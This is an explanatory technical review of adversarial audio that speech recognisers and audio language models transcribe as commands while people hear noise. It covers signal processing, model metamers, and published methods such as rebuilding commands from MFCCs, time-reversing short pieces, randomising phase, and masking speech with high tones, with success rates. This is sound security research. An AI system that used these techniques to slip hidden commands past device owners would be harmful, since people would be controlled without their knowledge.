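# Adversarial audio with no intelligible speech

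## How speech recognisers process sound, and which sounds are at issue

A speech recogniser turns sound into text. It transcribes some sounds as words even though people hear them as static, hissing or gibberish, and a voice assistant may then carry out a command in that text. Since at least 2015, security researchers have made such sounds to test whether someone could command a device without its owner noticing. They call a sound adversarial if its maker designed it to cause this kind of error, although noise that nobody designed can cause it too.

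For *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues played a distorted "OK Google" to two smartphones from loudspeakers about three metres away. The phones accepted it in 38 of 40 trials, compared with 36 for the clean recording. Listeners hired online got the right meaning in 86 of 376 transcriptions of the distorted phrase, compared with 356 of 400 for the clean one. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) compared these sounds to "scratchy static" and to the voice of a demon. Two journalists tried the recordings on their own phones, through laptop speakers, with limited success. A question about the phone's location once came out as "Frank Ocean".

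The gap between phone and listener begins with what a recogniser keeps of a sound and what it discards.

### From a waveform to thirteen numbers

CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that Carlini and colleagues also attacked, follows the classic design.

A microphone delivers sound as a list of numbers, here 16,000 a second, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Preprocessing removes frequencies outside the range of the voice and drops stretches that are too quiet. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, reports that some systems also run a voice activity detector at this point, which decides whether a stretch of sound contains speech. If a system checks only energy and frequency, a loud enough noise in the voice band passes both checks.

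Sphinx then cuts the sound into overlapping frames of 410 samples, or about 26 milliseconds, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. Within each frame, it weakens the low frequencies, tapers the two ends, and applies a Fourier transform, which expresses the frame as a sum of waves at fixed frequencies. The transform gives each frequency a complex number a + bi, which holds both the strength of the wave and its phase, or timing. Sphinx computes 257 of these numbers and keeps only a² + b² for each, which gives the squared magnitude spectrum. This discards the phase, so frames with quite different waveforms can produce the same spectrum.

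Next come the mel bands, which imitate the ear's coarser grasp of high pitches. The usual formula turns a frequency f in hertz into m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels. By that formula the step from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers about 521 mels, and the step from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz only about 138, so bands of equal width in mels are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. Sphinx adds up its 257 values within 40 bands and takes the logarithm of each sum, because loudness as people perceive it grows much more slowly than intensity. (A sound has to be eight times as intense to seem twice as loud, by the figure Abdullah and colleagues give.)

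A discrete cosine transform finishes the job. It describes the profile of the 40 values as a sum of curves, from the broadest to the finest, and Sphinx keeps the first 13. Dropping the fine detail makes the result less sensitive to a change in pitch. These 13 numbers are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, and Carlini and colleagues write the whole computation in one line:

MFCC(x) = C log(B ‖Ax‖²)

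Here x is the frame's 410 samples. A stands for the filter, the taper and the Fourier transform, B for the summing into 40 bands, and C for the cosine transform down to 13 coefficients. The squaring and the logarithm apply to each number separately. Sphinx then subtracts a running average from each coefficient and adds two more sets of 13 numbers, one for how fast the coefficients are changing and one for how fast that rate is changing, so each frame reaches the next stage as 39 numbers.

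### From numbers to words

The acoustic model matches these numbers to speech sounds. In Sphinx the units are phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the "p" in "pay". Sphinx splits every phoneme into a beginning, a middle and an end, and models each part with a mixture of eight Gaussian distributions over the 39 numbers. From these it computes how probable a given frame would be if the speaker were at that point in that phoneme. A search then looks for the most probable path through the phonemes, keeping the 100 best candidates as it goes and considering only paths that form words in a dictionary. Later recognisers replace the Gaussians with a neural network. The network may give a probability for each letter in each frame, so a decoding step has to turn raw output such as "llo-ockk" into "lock".

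The recogniser also uses a language model, which estimates how probable a word is after the words before it. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2018) explains that, for a sound X, a recogniser picks the words W that make P(X | W) × P(W) largest, where P(X | W) is the probability of the sound given the words and P(W) is the language model's estimate. The language model corrects mistakes in matching sounds to words when the speaker is honest, but it may introduce them when an attacker plays nonsense. Once a meaningless syllable has been recognised as "turn", the words "on" and "light" become likely continuations, so the next syllables can resemble them less closely and still be accepted. This effect is inferred from the design of such systems, but it is plausible.

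A recogniser's dictionary also affects what it returns. When Bispham and colleagues said "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times, it returned "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". Nothing in the output marked the input as meaningless. The running transcript they printed for a made-up phrase that rhymes with "Hey Google" went from "change" to "JD" to "hey dude", and settled on "hey Google".

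### Whisper and audio language models

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, keeps the first steps of this chain and replaces the rest. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Whisper takes 25-millisecond frames every 10 milliseconds and computes the logarithms of 80 mel bands, but omits the cosine transform. A neural network called the encoder turns up to 30 seconds of this spectrum into a sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. A decoder then writes the text piece by piece, based on the encoder's vectors and the text so far. Whisper thus combines the acoustic model and the language model in one network, and Radford and colleagues call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model".

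That network also partly serves as a voice activity detector. The training data included segments without speech, for which the decoder learned to produce a special no-speech marker. Other markers specify whether it should transcribe or translate. The decoder can also add text of its own. During development, Whisper tended to insert plausible but almost always wrong names of speakers, because many training transcripts contained such names. A short round of further training on transcripts without them corrected this.

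An audio language model is a language model that takes sound as input, usually through an encoder, and answers in text or speech. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual design into an encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's vectors into the language model's format, and the language model itself. The converted vectors enter the language model in much the same way as pieces of typed text (*OmniDrop*, 2026). The system can therefore answer without first producing a transcript that a person or a filter could inspect.

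Qwen2-Audio, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical case and a frequent target of attacks. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, started its encoder from a version of Whisper with 128 mel bands and connected it to a language model with about seven billion parameters. In voice chat, users can speak to it without typing. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the related model Qwen3.5-Omni has an encoder of its own and can search the web and call software functions in response to audio, so a misrecognised sound can trigger an action as well as a wrong sentence.

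| System | Mel bands | Cosine transform | One vector passed on for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx, as attacked in 2016 | 40 | yes, 13 coefficients kept | 10 ms |
| Whisper (2022) | 80 | no | 20 ms |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 128 | no | 40 ms |
| Qwen3.5-Omni (2026) | 128 | no | 160 ms |

All four systems start from frames of 25 or 26 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds. The newer systems represent the spectrum in finer detail, and every redesign has kept the mel spectrum. Even *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026), which removes the encoder, feeds 80 log-mel values per frame through a small projection into the language model.

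Some recognisers instead work on the raw waveform, as Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues point out in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019). Others convert sound into discrete audio tokens, which are entries from a fixed list. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) gives its language model both these tokens and continuous vectors. Luo and colleagues argue that continuous vectors preserve more of the voice and give an attacker more opportunity, while tokens may lose acoustic cues that matter for safety.

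A phone or smart speaker listens all the time for a wake word, such as "OK Google" or "Alexa", and takes commands only after detecting it. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) points out that an attacker has to get the wake word accepted before any other command will work. The paper's title is a phrase that Google's assistant of the time often mistook for "OK Google". A program that passes recordings to an audio language model doesn't require a wake word.

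### The sounds at issue

Carlini and colleagues state the attacker's problem formally. Let f be the recogniser, y the text of the command the attacker wants, and A the set of sounds that a person would not recognise as speech. The attacker must find an input x ∈ A such that f(x) = y.

A computer can check whether f(x) = y, but listeners must judge whether x belongs to A, and they disagree. Most could not understand the distorted "OK Google", though some could. The wording is also strict enough to exclude a garbled voice that nobody can follow, since it is still recognisably a voice, and a transcription test shows only whether people made out the words. The looser condition that people cannot make out the words covers all the sounds below.

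Obfuscated commands begin as ordinary speech, recorded or synthetic. The attacker processes the recording so that people should no longer understand it but the recogniser still transcribes it correctly. Traces of the voice often remain. When Vaidya and colleagues asked listeners to write down a mangled "OK Google", the answers included "cookie coo coo" and "Hoo Hee Hoo Haw".

An attacker can make optimised noise without a recording, by adjusting a waveform step by step until the model gives the chosen output. The commands of this kind that Carlini and colleagues built for Sphinx sound much like white noise.

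Nonsense syllables are clear speech without meaning. Bispham and colleagues made theirs by swapping the consonants at the start of command words and discarding any results that were real English words. Nonsense syllables fall outside A as Carlini and colleagues define it, since anyone can hear that a voice is speaking. They belong here because the listener gets no message from them.

Ordinary noise, such as applause or the hum of a fan, involves no attacker and no chosen y. The recogniser should return nothing, and any text it does return is a hallucinated transcript. How often this happens gives some indication of how carefully an attacker must design a noise to make the recogniser return text.

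Attacks hidden in clear audio and inaudible attacks are related to noise-like attacks but separate from them. The first kind adds a small change δ to clear speech or music x, so that the listener hears only the original. Abdullah and colleagues write its goal as minimising l(f(x + δ), y) + c·‖δ‖, where l measures how far the recogniser's output f(x + δ) is from the target text y, and the last term penalises a large change. A noise-like attack has no original to stay close to, so the attacker can drop that penalty. Most research has gone into hidden changes. Of the 18 attacks in the survey's 2020 table, 12 sound clean, four sound like noise and two are inaudible. Some inaudible attacks use ultrasound to carry an ordinary spoken command, which the microphone shifts down into the range of normal speech.

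### What the attacker knows, and how the sound arrives

In a full-access, or "white-box", attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the model's internals to design the sound. In the attack on Sphinx, the attacker knew the parameters of every Gaussian and the dictionary that maps words to phonemes. With this information, an attacker can calculate which change to the waveform brings the output closer to the target. This is possible with open models, but the makers of commercial assistants keep their models' internals secret.

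In a query-only, or "black-box", attack, the attacker can only submit sounds and read the output. More detailed output helps the attacker. For example, the Google interface that Vaidya and colleagues used in 2015 returned up to five possible transcriptions with a confidence value for each, rather than a single line of text. Queries can cost money, and making many of them may attract attention.

In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues found that sounds made by gradient-based optimisation with full access to one recogniser almost never worked on another, even when the two had the same architecture, data and settings and were only trained separately. Such sounds are therefore an unreliable way to attack a recogniser whose details are secret. Methods that exploit the signal processing depend less on the particular model, because so many models share that processing.

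How the sound is delivered matters about as much. A file reaches the recogniser exactly as the attacker made it. Over the air, the sound passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, and each alters it. A telephone line adds compression and lost packets. Carlini and colleagues' first optimised commands worked as files but failed when played from a loudspeaker, partly because they contained spikes too abrupt for a speaker membrane to follow. Bispham and colleagues took 15 nonsense versions of the wake word and 15 of various commands, all of which had worked as files. Four of the 225 combinations worked when played to the assistant over the air in a new synthetic voice.

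Audio language models could realistically be given adversarial audio as a file. Chu and colleagues write that people often use Qwen2-Audio's analysis mode offline, on audio files, and that the model itself identifies which parts of the audio are commands.

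## Why a noise and a sentence can look alike to a recogniser

A recogniser converts sound to text in several steps. If two different sounds produce the same numbers at any step, it returns the same text for both, because every later step works on identical input. Almost every step discards some information, so such collisions are unavoidable. Abdullah and colleagues built their 2019 attacks on these collisions. They argued that making the model more robust would not easily stop the attacks, because the model receives "virtually identical" features from the clean command and the distorted one.

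The argument holds for each step alone, but much less well for a whole recording. Much of the difference between what people and recognisers accept seems to arise later, in the trained network.

### Many sounds, one result

A recogniser that samples sound 16,000 times a second can represent only frequencies below 8,000 hertz, so a filter removes everything higher before sampling. Speech with a loud 10,000-hertz whistle over it therefore gives the same samples as the speech alone, although people nearby would hear the whistle. (Without the filter, the whistle would reappear as a false lower tone.)

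The magnitude step also causes collisions. The four-sample frame (1, 2, 3, 4) has the Fourier transform (10, −2+2i, −2, −2−2i), whose magnitudes are (10, 2√2, 2, 2√2). The reversed frame (4, 3, 2, 1) has the transform (10, 2−2i, 2, 2+2i), with the same magnitudes. This happens with any frame, because reversal changes only the phases. The four complex numbers determine the four samples completely, so information is lost only when the recogniser drops the phase. Abdullah and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the Fourier transform itself as many-to-one, meaning that different inputs give the same output.

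A mel band then stores a single weighted sum of energies. If two neighbouring frequencies have equal weight in a band, energies of 3 and 1 give the same result as energies of 1 and 3. Using more bands merges fewer frequencies. By the usual mel formula, 40 bands spaced evenly on the mel scale from 0 to 8,000 hertz lie about 44 hertz apart at the bottom and 520 at the top. With 128 bands, the spacing falls to about 14 and 170 hertz. The transform of a 25-millisecond frame has only one value every 40 hertz, so the lowest of the 128 bands merge nothing.

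Sphinx keeps only 13 of its 40 cosine coefficients, so any two frames that differ only in the other 27 become identical.

### How many numbers survive

One can count how many numbers describe a second of sound at each stage. The table assumes 16,000 samples and 100 frames a second.

| Stage | Sphinx | Whisper with 80 bands | Whisper with 128 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
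| Magnitudes | 25,700 | 20,100 | 20,100 |
| Mel bands | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,800 |
| MFCCs | 1,300 | none | none |
| Final count as a share of the waveform | 8% | 50% | 80% |

Sphinx's other 26 numbers per frame add nothing to this count, since it calculates them from the 13 coefficients of neighbouring frames.

When a smooth calculation turns a waveform into fewer numbers, many other waveforms generally give the same result. They can vary in at least as many independent directions as the number of inputs minus the number of outputs. For a second of speech, that is at least 14,700 directions with 13 MFCCs and at least 3,200 with 128 mel bands. The fixed signal processing in newer models therefore leaves an attacker less room, though still some. The count doesn't measure how these waveforms sound, and they could all sound like the original sentence.

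Newer systems also have many-to-one steps, but they learn them. If the encoder of an audio language model gives two sounds the same vectors, the language model can't distinguish them, however capable it is. Discrete tokens are coarser than vectors. According to *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, Spirit-LM, a model of speech and text, uses a basic set of 500 speech units. Each unit therefore carries less than nine bits. The units come from HuBERT, a speech model whose training labels were made by clustering MFCCs. A network can thus learn from the old 13-number style of summary without computing it when in use.

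### Why overlapping frames matter

The reversal example ignores the overlap between a recogniser's frames. Suppose a recording consists of the samples 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the recogniser takes frames of four samples, starting a new frame every two samples. The frames are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5, 6). Reversing the first frame does not change its magnitudes, but it turns the second frame into (2, 1, 5, 6).

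An attacker can't restore the second frame's magnitudes by choosing a new ending. To match the magnitudes of (3, 4, 5, 6), the four samples must add up to 18 or −18, and their squares must add up to 86. The first two samples are already fixed at 2 and 1, so the last two would have to add up to 15 or −21, and their squares to 81. But if the squares of two numbers add up to 81, their sum must lie between about −12.7 and 12.7.

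The same holds at full scale. Each new frame in Sphinx adds 160 samples and yields 257 magnitudes, so there are more magnitudes than samples to determine. Nawab, Quatieri and Lim showed in 1983 that, under mild conditions, the magnitudes of overlapping frames determine a signal up to its overall sign, and flipping the sign of a recording makes no audible difference. One condition is that the signal has no long stretches of exact silence, because the parts on either side of such a stretch could change sign separately.

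In 1984, Griffin and Lim published a practical way to recover a signal from its magnitudes. The method starts with guessed phases and builds a waveform from the overlapping frames. It then transforms that waveform, keeps the new phases, puts the wanted magnitudes back, and repeats. The result is usually approximate, but engineers use the method to make speech from spectrograms. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, cite a fast version of it for producing speeded-up and slowed-down speech.

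Dropping the phase gives an attacker almost no freedom over a whole recording, because little except the sentence itself has exactly the same overlapping magnitudes. The freedom comes mainly from the mel bands and the discarded coefficients, but a sound that matches a sentence closely may still be intelligible. Adolfi and colleagues used hybrid sounds that keep the rise and fall of speech within each frequency band but replace the fine detail with noise. These sounds become more intelligible to both people and recognisers as the number of bands increases. A sound that shares a detailed mel spectrum with a sentence should therefore tend to sound like a rough version of that sentence.

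### People understand reversed speech too

Since the 1990s, psychologists have cut speech recordings into short pieces of equal length and played each piece backwards, keeping the pieces in their original order. If matching magnitudes within a frame were enough to make audio intelligible to a recogniser but not to people, people should be unable to understand speech reversed in pieces of about 25 milliseconds.

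Listeners can still understand speech that has been cut into short pieces with each piece played backwards. In *Perceptual Restoration of Temporally Distorted Speech in L1 vs. L2*, native listeners wrote down 97 per cent of words correctly with 10-millisecond pieces, 95 per cent with 30-millisecond pieces, 64 per cent at 50 milliseconds and 24 per cent at 90. Ueda, Nakajima and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech*, tested 117 native speakers of English, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Understanding was almost intact for pieces shorter than 45 milliseconds and fell to half at between 66 and 82 milliseconds, depending on the language. *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* attributes this to the slow rise and fall in the strength of speech, which short reversals largely preserve. Knowing the language also helps. Non-native listeners in the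 first study got only 51 per cent of words at 10 milliseconds and 40 per cent at 30.

Adolfi and colleagues gave the same kind of speech to four neural recognisers, using 58 piece lengths from 0.125 to 1,200 milliseconds. The recognisers' scores rose and fell at much the same lengths as people's. One of the four, wav2vec 2.0, takes the raw waveform and has no built-in step that discards phase, so its tolerance for reversal must come from training, and probably reflects where speech carries its information. Adolfi and colleagues deliberately kept the comparison rough, judging the shapes of the curves by eye against human results from earlier experiments. An attacker needs only a narrow range of lengths at which the machine still recognises the speech and a listener no longer can, and this comparison could miss such a range.

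They found the clearest mismatch in the opposite direction, when they compressed speech in time and inserted silences to restore its original duration. All four recognisers got steadily worse, whereas such silences are known to help people recover much of the intelligibility lost to compression.

Abdullah and colleagues reversed pieces much shorter than a frame. In their tests over the air, the shortest pieces that worked ranged from 1.00 to 3.36 milliseconds, depending on the recogniser. The four-sample example doesn't apply here, because a 25-millisecond frame contains many reversed pieces and the distances between sounds in different pieces change. For example, the frame (1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0) has two clicks three samples apart. Reversing each pair of samples gives (0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0), which puts the clicks side by side and raises the magnitude at the lowest frequency above zero from 1 to √7,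 or about 2.6. The recogniser therefore receives different features from those of the clean command, and still returns the right text only because its model tolerates the difference.

Speech reversed at this scale may be harder for people to understand than speech reversed at 25 milliseconds. Adolfi and colleagues found that people understand speech perfectly when the reversed pieces last 5 to 50 milliseconds. Gotoh, Tohyama and Houtgast (2017), in *The effect of permutations of time samples in the speech waveform*, also found perfect understanding with frames containing only a few samples. The pieces that Abdullah and colleagues used fall between these two ranges. Their rule that smaller pieces always mean more distortion can't hold at the smallest sizes, since reversing a piece one sample long changes nothing.

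### What the trained network discards

The fixed processing thus explains only part of the gap between people and recognisers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*) measured how much the trained layers contribute, using two networks that pick out the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Each network first converts the sound into a cochleagram, a fixed representation modelled on the inner ear that plays the same role as the mel spectrum, and then processes it in a series of trained stages.

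A model metamer is a sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural sound at a chosen stage of a network. Activations are the numbers a stage passes on. The name comes from perception research, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people can't tell apart.

To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations A for a clip of speech, then started again from faint white noise. They adjusted the noise over 24,000 steps to reduce

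‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ stands for the activations that the noise produces. The network itself stayed fixed. Nothing in this formula pushes the sound towards speech or away from it, so the result shows what the network leaves open. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original far better than those of randomly paired sounds did, and if the network chose the same word for both. In a network of this kind, a match at one stage carries through to all later ones.

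Twenty people then tried to identify the middle word from a list of 793. Metamers from the early stages generally resembled the original clips, and people could recognise them. Metamers from the late stages of both networks sounded like noise, and people recognised far fewer of them, though the networks still recognised them.

The best evidence on which stage of a recogniser makes noise and speech look alike comes from Feather and colleagues. A sound that matched speech just after the fixed processing still sounded like speech, but a sound that matched it only deep in the trained network often did not. This result may not carry over to Sphinx, whose 13 coefficients are a much cruder summary of the sound. They also tested a hand-built model of hearing that averages sound statistics over time, and people could not recognise its speech metamers either. Fixed processing can therefore also make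 an unrecognisable sound match speech if it discards enough information.

Much of what a network discards is also peculiar to that network. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks, and the ones people failed to recognise were mostly ones the other networks also failed to recognise. This fits the earlier finding that noise optimised for one recogniser almost never works on another. However, metamers transferred somewhat better between the speech networks than between image networks, perhaps because all the speech networks shared the cochleagram.

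The same group had already found a partial remedy in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019). They changed their networks to reduce aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a network thins out its data too abruptly. People then recognised more of the speech metamers, but still not those from the deepest layers.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched images to several networks at once. People could recognise these images more easily than late-stage metamers of single networks, which remained unrecognisable. If the same is true of sound, an attacker faces a trade-off, because a noise that works on many recognisers will tend to sound more like speech. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) generated metamers for networks that process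 graphs, and cites the 2023 results as a sign of a systematic mismatch between networks and human perception.

These experiments show that a network can be accurate on ordinary speech and still match words to a great many sounds that people would never accept as those words. They do not show how easily someone could find such noises for Whisper, because the speech networks tested only had to choose one word, whereas Whisper must produce a whole transcript.

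Perhaps every recogniser, human or machine, has blind spots that others don't share. Feather and colleagues can't rule this out, because making a metamer for a listener would require access to that person's brain activity. They reply that changes to training and design considerably reduced the networks' blind spots, so a recogniser doesn't need to have so many.

### Would a more robust model help?

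Abdullah and colleagues' conclusion would follow if the features were identical. They are identical for tones above the filter's limit, and no training can teach a model to distinguish identical inputs. The attacker still has to drown out the speech with those tones, because the listener can hear both.

Abdullah and colleagues' own results suggest that the model matters for reversal and altered phase. Houndify's recogniser accepted pieces of 1.00 millisecond, while Google's needed 1.47, IBM's 2.42 and Bing's 3.36. Differences in signal processing might explain some of that spread, but they can't easily explain why Kaldi-DNN, an open-source neural recogniser, rejected all of the first samples played over the air. Abdullah and colleagues attributed this to its training data, which they believed contained too little noisy speech. Kaldi-DNN later accepted less distorted samples.

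Randomising the phase also worked less often than reversal, which the researchers attribute to not knowing the settings of each recogniser's Fourier transform. Those settings matter because phase affects the features when frames overlap, since new phases in one set of frames change the magnitudes in another.

A further result points the same way. They report that their attack worked on Mozilla DeepSpeech, which by their account has no predefined signal processing. In that case, identical output from such processing can't be the explanation. (Adolfi and colleagues describe the version of DeepSpeech they tested as taking MFCCs, so the example is less clear than it looks.)

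Training can also change what a network accepts. In adversarial training, developers search for small changes that make the network fail, then train it on the altered examples. Feather and colleagues trained their speech networks this way with altered waveforms, and people recognised the metamers from those networks better in four of five comparisons. Altering the cochleagram instead helped more. Random changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit. Many late-stage metamers still remained unrecognisable.

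Part of the reason is that a recogniser usually counts as robust if it still returns "pay" for every slightly altered recording in which people hear "pay". It can pass that test and also return "pay" for thousands of noises in which people hear no words. Among the adversarially trained speech networks, Feather and colleagues found no obvious link between resistance to small changes and how recognisable the metamers were to people. A developer who tests only for changes hidden in clear speech could therefore fail to notice that a recogniser returns words for noise.

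Abdullah and colleagues were right that ordinary robustness offers no guarantee, but they overstated the reason. Unless a filter removes the difference entirely, the noise and the sentence have similar but not identical features, so a model could use the remaining difference to tell them apart. Doing so may make it worse at understanding people in noisy rooms, which requires tolerating distortion. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that Kaldi-DNN, which rejected their most distorted commands, was just worse at coping with noise.

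## Experiments that turn recorded commands into noise

An attacker who can't see inside a recogniser can still take a recording that it transcribes correctly and gradually degrade it. Eventually the recogniser will fail to transcribe the words and people will fail to understand them. The attack works if people stop understanding the words while the recogniser still transcribes them correctly.

In 2015, Vaidya and colleagues tried to turn recorded commands into noise by rebuilding the speech from its MFCCs. All four of them were on the team led by Carlini that repeated the method a year later under harder conditions. In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues distorted the waveform directly. Bispham and colleagues kept the sound clear but changed the syllables.

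### Rebuilding speech from its MFCCs

The first method computes the MFCCs of a spoken command and then reconstructs a sound from them. The reconstructed sound should keep the information a recogniser uses and lose some of what people rely on. The program has to fill in the phase and fine detail that MFCCs lack, so the result is noisy.

Google did not publish its recogniser's settings, so Vaidya and colleagues had to experiment with the frame length, the step between frames, the number of mel bands and the number of coefficients kept. Longer frames blur fast changes, such as the burst of a "p", and larger steps produce fewer frames per second. Using fewer bands or coefficients makes the spectrum coarser.

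The researchers changed one setting at a time and sent each rebuilt sound to Google's recogniser. They scored each transcript by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the transcript of the untouched recording. From these scores they found the range of each setting within which the recogniser still got the words roughly right, and they made their candidate sounds using values from those ranges.

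Carlini and colleagues describe the search as a loop with two tests. If the recogniser rejects a candidate, the attacker rebuilds the command with more detail. If the recogniser accepts it, a person listens, and if that person understands it, the attacker rebuilds it with less detail. The attacker keeps a sound that the recogniser accepts and the listener can't understand. The attacker does all this in advance, so the victim hears only the finished sound.

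The listening test is the weak part of the loop because people who know a phrase tend to hear it. Abdullah and colleagues therefore withhold the words on their page of sample recordings, warning that anyone who has read them will immediately understand the audio.

For their own trial, Vaidya and colleagues recorded the wake word and commands to make a phone call, send a text message and open two websites. Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 rebuilt versions and picked out 105 between them. They then had people online transcribe these and favoured the ones that were hardest to transcribe. Every version they selected worked on a Samsung phone running Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, when played from loudspeakers about 30 centimetres away in a fairly quiet room.

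The trial proved that such sounds exist, but it gives no useful success rate, because the researchers do not report how many earlier versions Google's recogniser rejected or how many times they played each final one. They expected the method to work on other recognisers that use MFCCs, but tested only Google's.

### How often phones accepted the rebuilt commands

The 2016 repeat does give rates. Carlini and colleagues again adjusted the four settings by hand. They placed loudspeakers about three metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 in a conference room, and both phones used Google's recogniser. Ceiling speakers played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause. At the phones, the commands measured 88 decibels and the background 73, which makes a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels. The command therefore had about 32 times the power of the background. (Ordinary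 conversation is around 60 decibels, so these commands were loud.)

| Phrase | Normal version accepted | Obfuscated version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 36 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 30 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| "Call 911" | 36 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| All three | 102 of 120 (85%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |

Obfuscation lowered the average success rate from 85 to 60 per cent, but the effect varied widely between commands. The wake word succeeded in two more trials when obfuscated, a difference that could easily be chance. Successes fell by two-fifths for "turn on airplane mode" and by more than half for "call 911".

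One likely reason is that makers tune their assistants to catch the wake word. Abdullah and colleagues left wake words out of their tests because this tuning might help wake words survive more distortion than other phrases, which would bias the results. But an attacker also needs the assistant to recognize the command. If the two steps succeed independently, an obfuscated "OK Google" followed by an obfuscated "turn on airplane mode" would work about 43 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for the normal versions.

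"Call 911" also failed as a hidden command, because online listeners understood the obfuscated version at least as well as the normal one. The researchers had thought the obfuscated version unintelligible when they chose it. They seem to have used one obfuscated version of each phrase throughout, in which case the 120 obfuscated trials tested only three sounds.

The phones stopped identifying speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 5 decibels, where the command has about three times the power of the background. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the recogniser was designed to ignore distant sound, and their figures support this. Moving a loudspeaker from 3 to 3.5 metres lowers its level by only about 1.3 decibels in the open air, and by less in a room with echoes. With the ceiling speakers off, the room measured 53 decibels, so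 a command at the usual volume would still have been more than 30 decibels above the background. Loudness therefore can't explain the failure unless they measured the limit at a much lower volume.

Within those limits, quieter surroundings helped. With little background noise, phones often transcribed the obfuscated commands correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The success rate sometimes fell as the signal-to-noise ratio rose. The researchers attributed this to brief peaks in the background recordings.

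A larger test in the same paper involved much less selection by hand. To test defences, Carlini and colleagues made several obfuscated versions of each sentence in a collection of recorded American English. They sent 27,589 of these to Google's recogniser as files, with no added noise, and it transcribed 41.74 per cent correctly. They counted the best of the five transcripts Google returned for each file, so the rate would be lower on a phone that acts only on the first. This test is probably the better guide to how often the recogniser understands an arbitrary sentence obfuscated this way, but they report no listening test on these files, so it doesn't show whether people could understand them too.

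Research on Whisper, a newer recogniser, suggests that people can have the advantage over a machine when speech is badly damaged in this way. Noise-vocoded speech resembles the rebuilt commands. It keeps only the rise and fall of strength within each frequency channel and replaces the rest with noise. *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) compared Whisper on such speech with a model trained to recognise both words and speakers. Whisper did slightly better with 16 or 64 channels, but far worse with one or four. Its character error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number in the correct text, reached almost 2, which means it added a great deal of text that nobody spoke.

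Robert Shannon and colleagues showed in 1995 that practised listeners could follow sentences well with only three channels. If an attacker coarsened a command that far, Whisper would probably stop recognising it before a listener did. With more channels, the listener might still fail first, but the comparison did not test that.

### Four distortions of the waveform

Abdullah and colleagues avoided MFCCs and distorted the recording itself in four ways, each aimed at something a recogniser's signal processing discards or tolerates.

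The first method cuts the recording into very short pieces and reverses each one, leaving the pieces in order. Each piece keeps its magnitude spectrum, but the waveform jumps wherever two pieces meet, and people hear the jumps as noise. The pieces don't have to line up with the recogniser's frames, so an attacker doesn't need to know where those frames begin.

The second distortion randomises the phase but keeps the magnitude of each complex number a + bi in the Fourier transform:

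|a + bi| = √(a² + b²)

The program replaces a and b in the complex number a + bi with random numbers that give the same magnitude, √(a² + b²), and then converts the result back into sound. For example, 3 + 4i could become −4 + 3i or 5 + 0i, which also have magnitude 5. (The formula in the 2019 paper has a stray i after b².)

The third adds loud tones at frequencies above the limit of the recogniser's filter, to distract the listener from the speech. The researchers warn that such sounds can be painful.

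The fourth method speeds up the recording, which the paper describes as discarding samples without changing the spectrum. Dropping every second sample would also raise the voice by an octave, so the program presumably cut out short stretches and closed the gaps, as tempo controls in audio software do.

Speeding up a command is of little use to an attacker on its own. Adolfi and colleagues note that people can cope with speech played up to three or four times too fast, though less and less well, and found that the neural recognisers they tested declined in much the same way. Abdullah and colleagues also did not expect speed to be enough and combined it with other distortions. Their sample page includes a reversed, sped-up command for Wit.ai, a speech service, and a command for Kaldi-DNN that combines reversal with high tones. Such combinations are limited because a command already distorted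 as much as a recogniser can handle is less likely to be recognised after another distortion.

Ng and Lee (2021), in *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained neural recognisers on normal English and Mandarin speech and tested them on speech reversed in pieces of 5 to 50 milliseconds. In all four collections of recordings, errors rose with pieces of 5 milliseconds, fell between 10 and 20, and then climbed steadily up to 50. Ng and Lee suggest that the jumps between pieces cause the peak at 5 milliseconds, which would mean that the same noise affects both people and recognisers.

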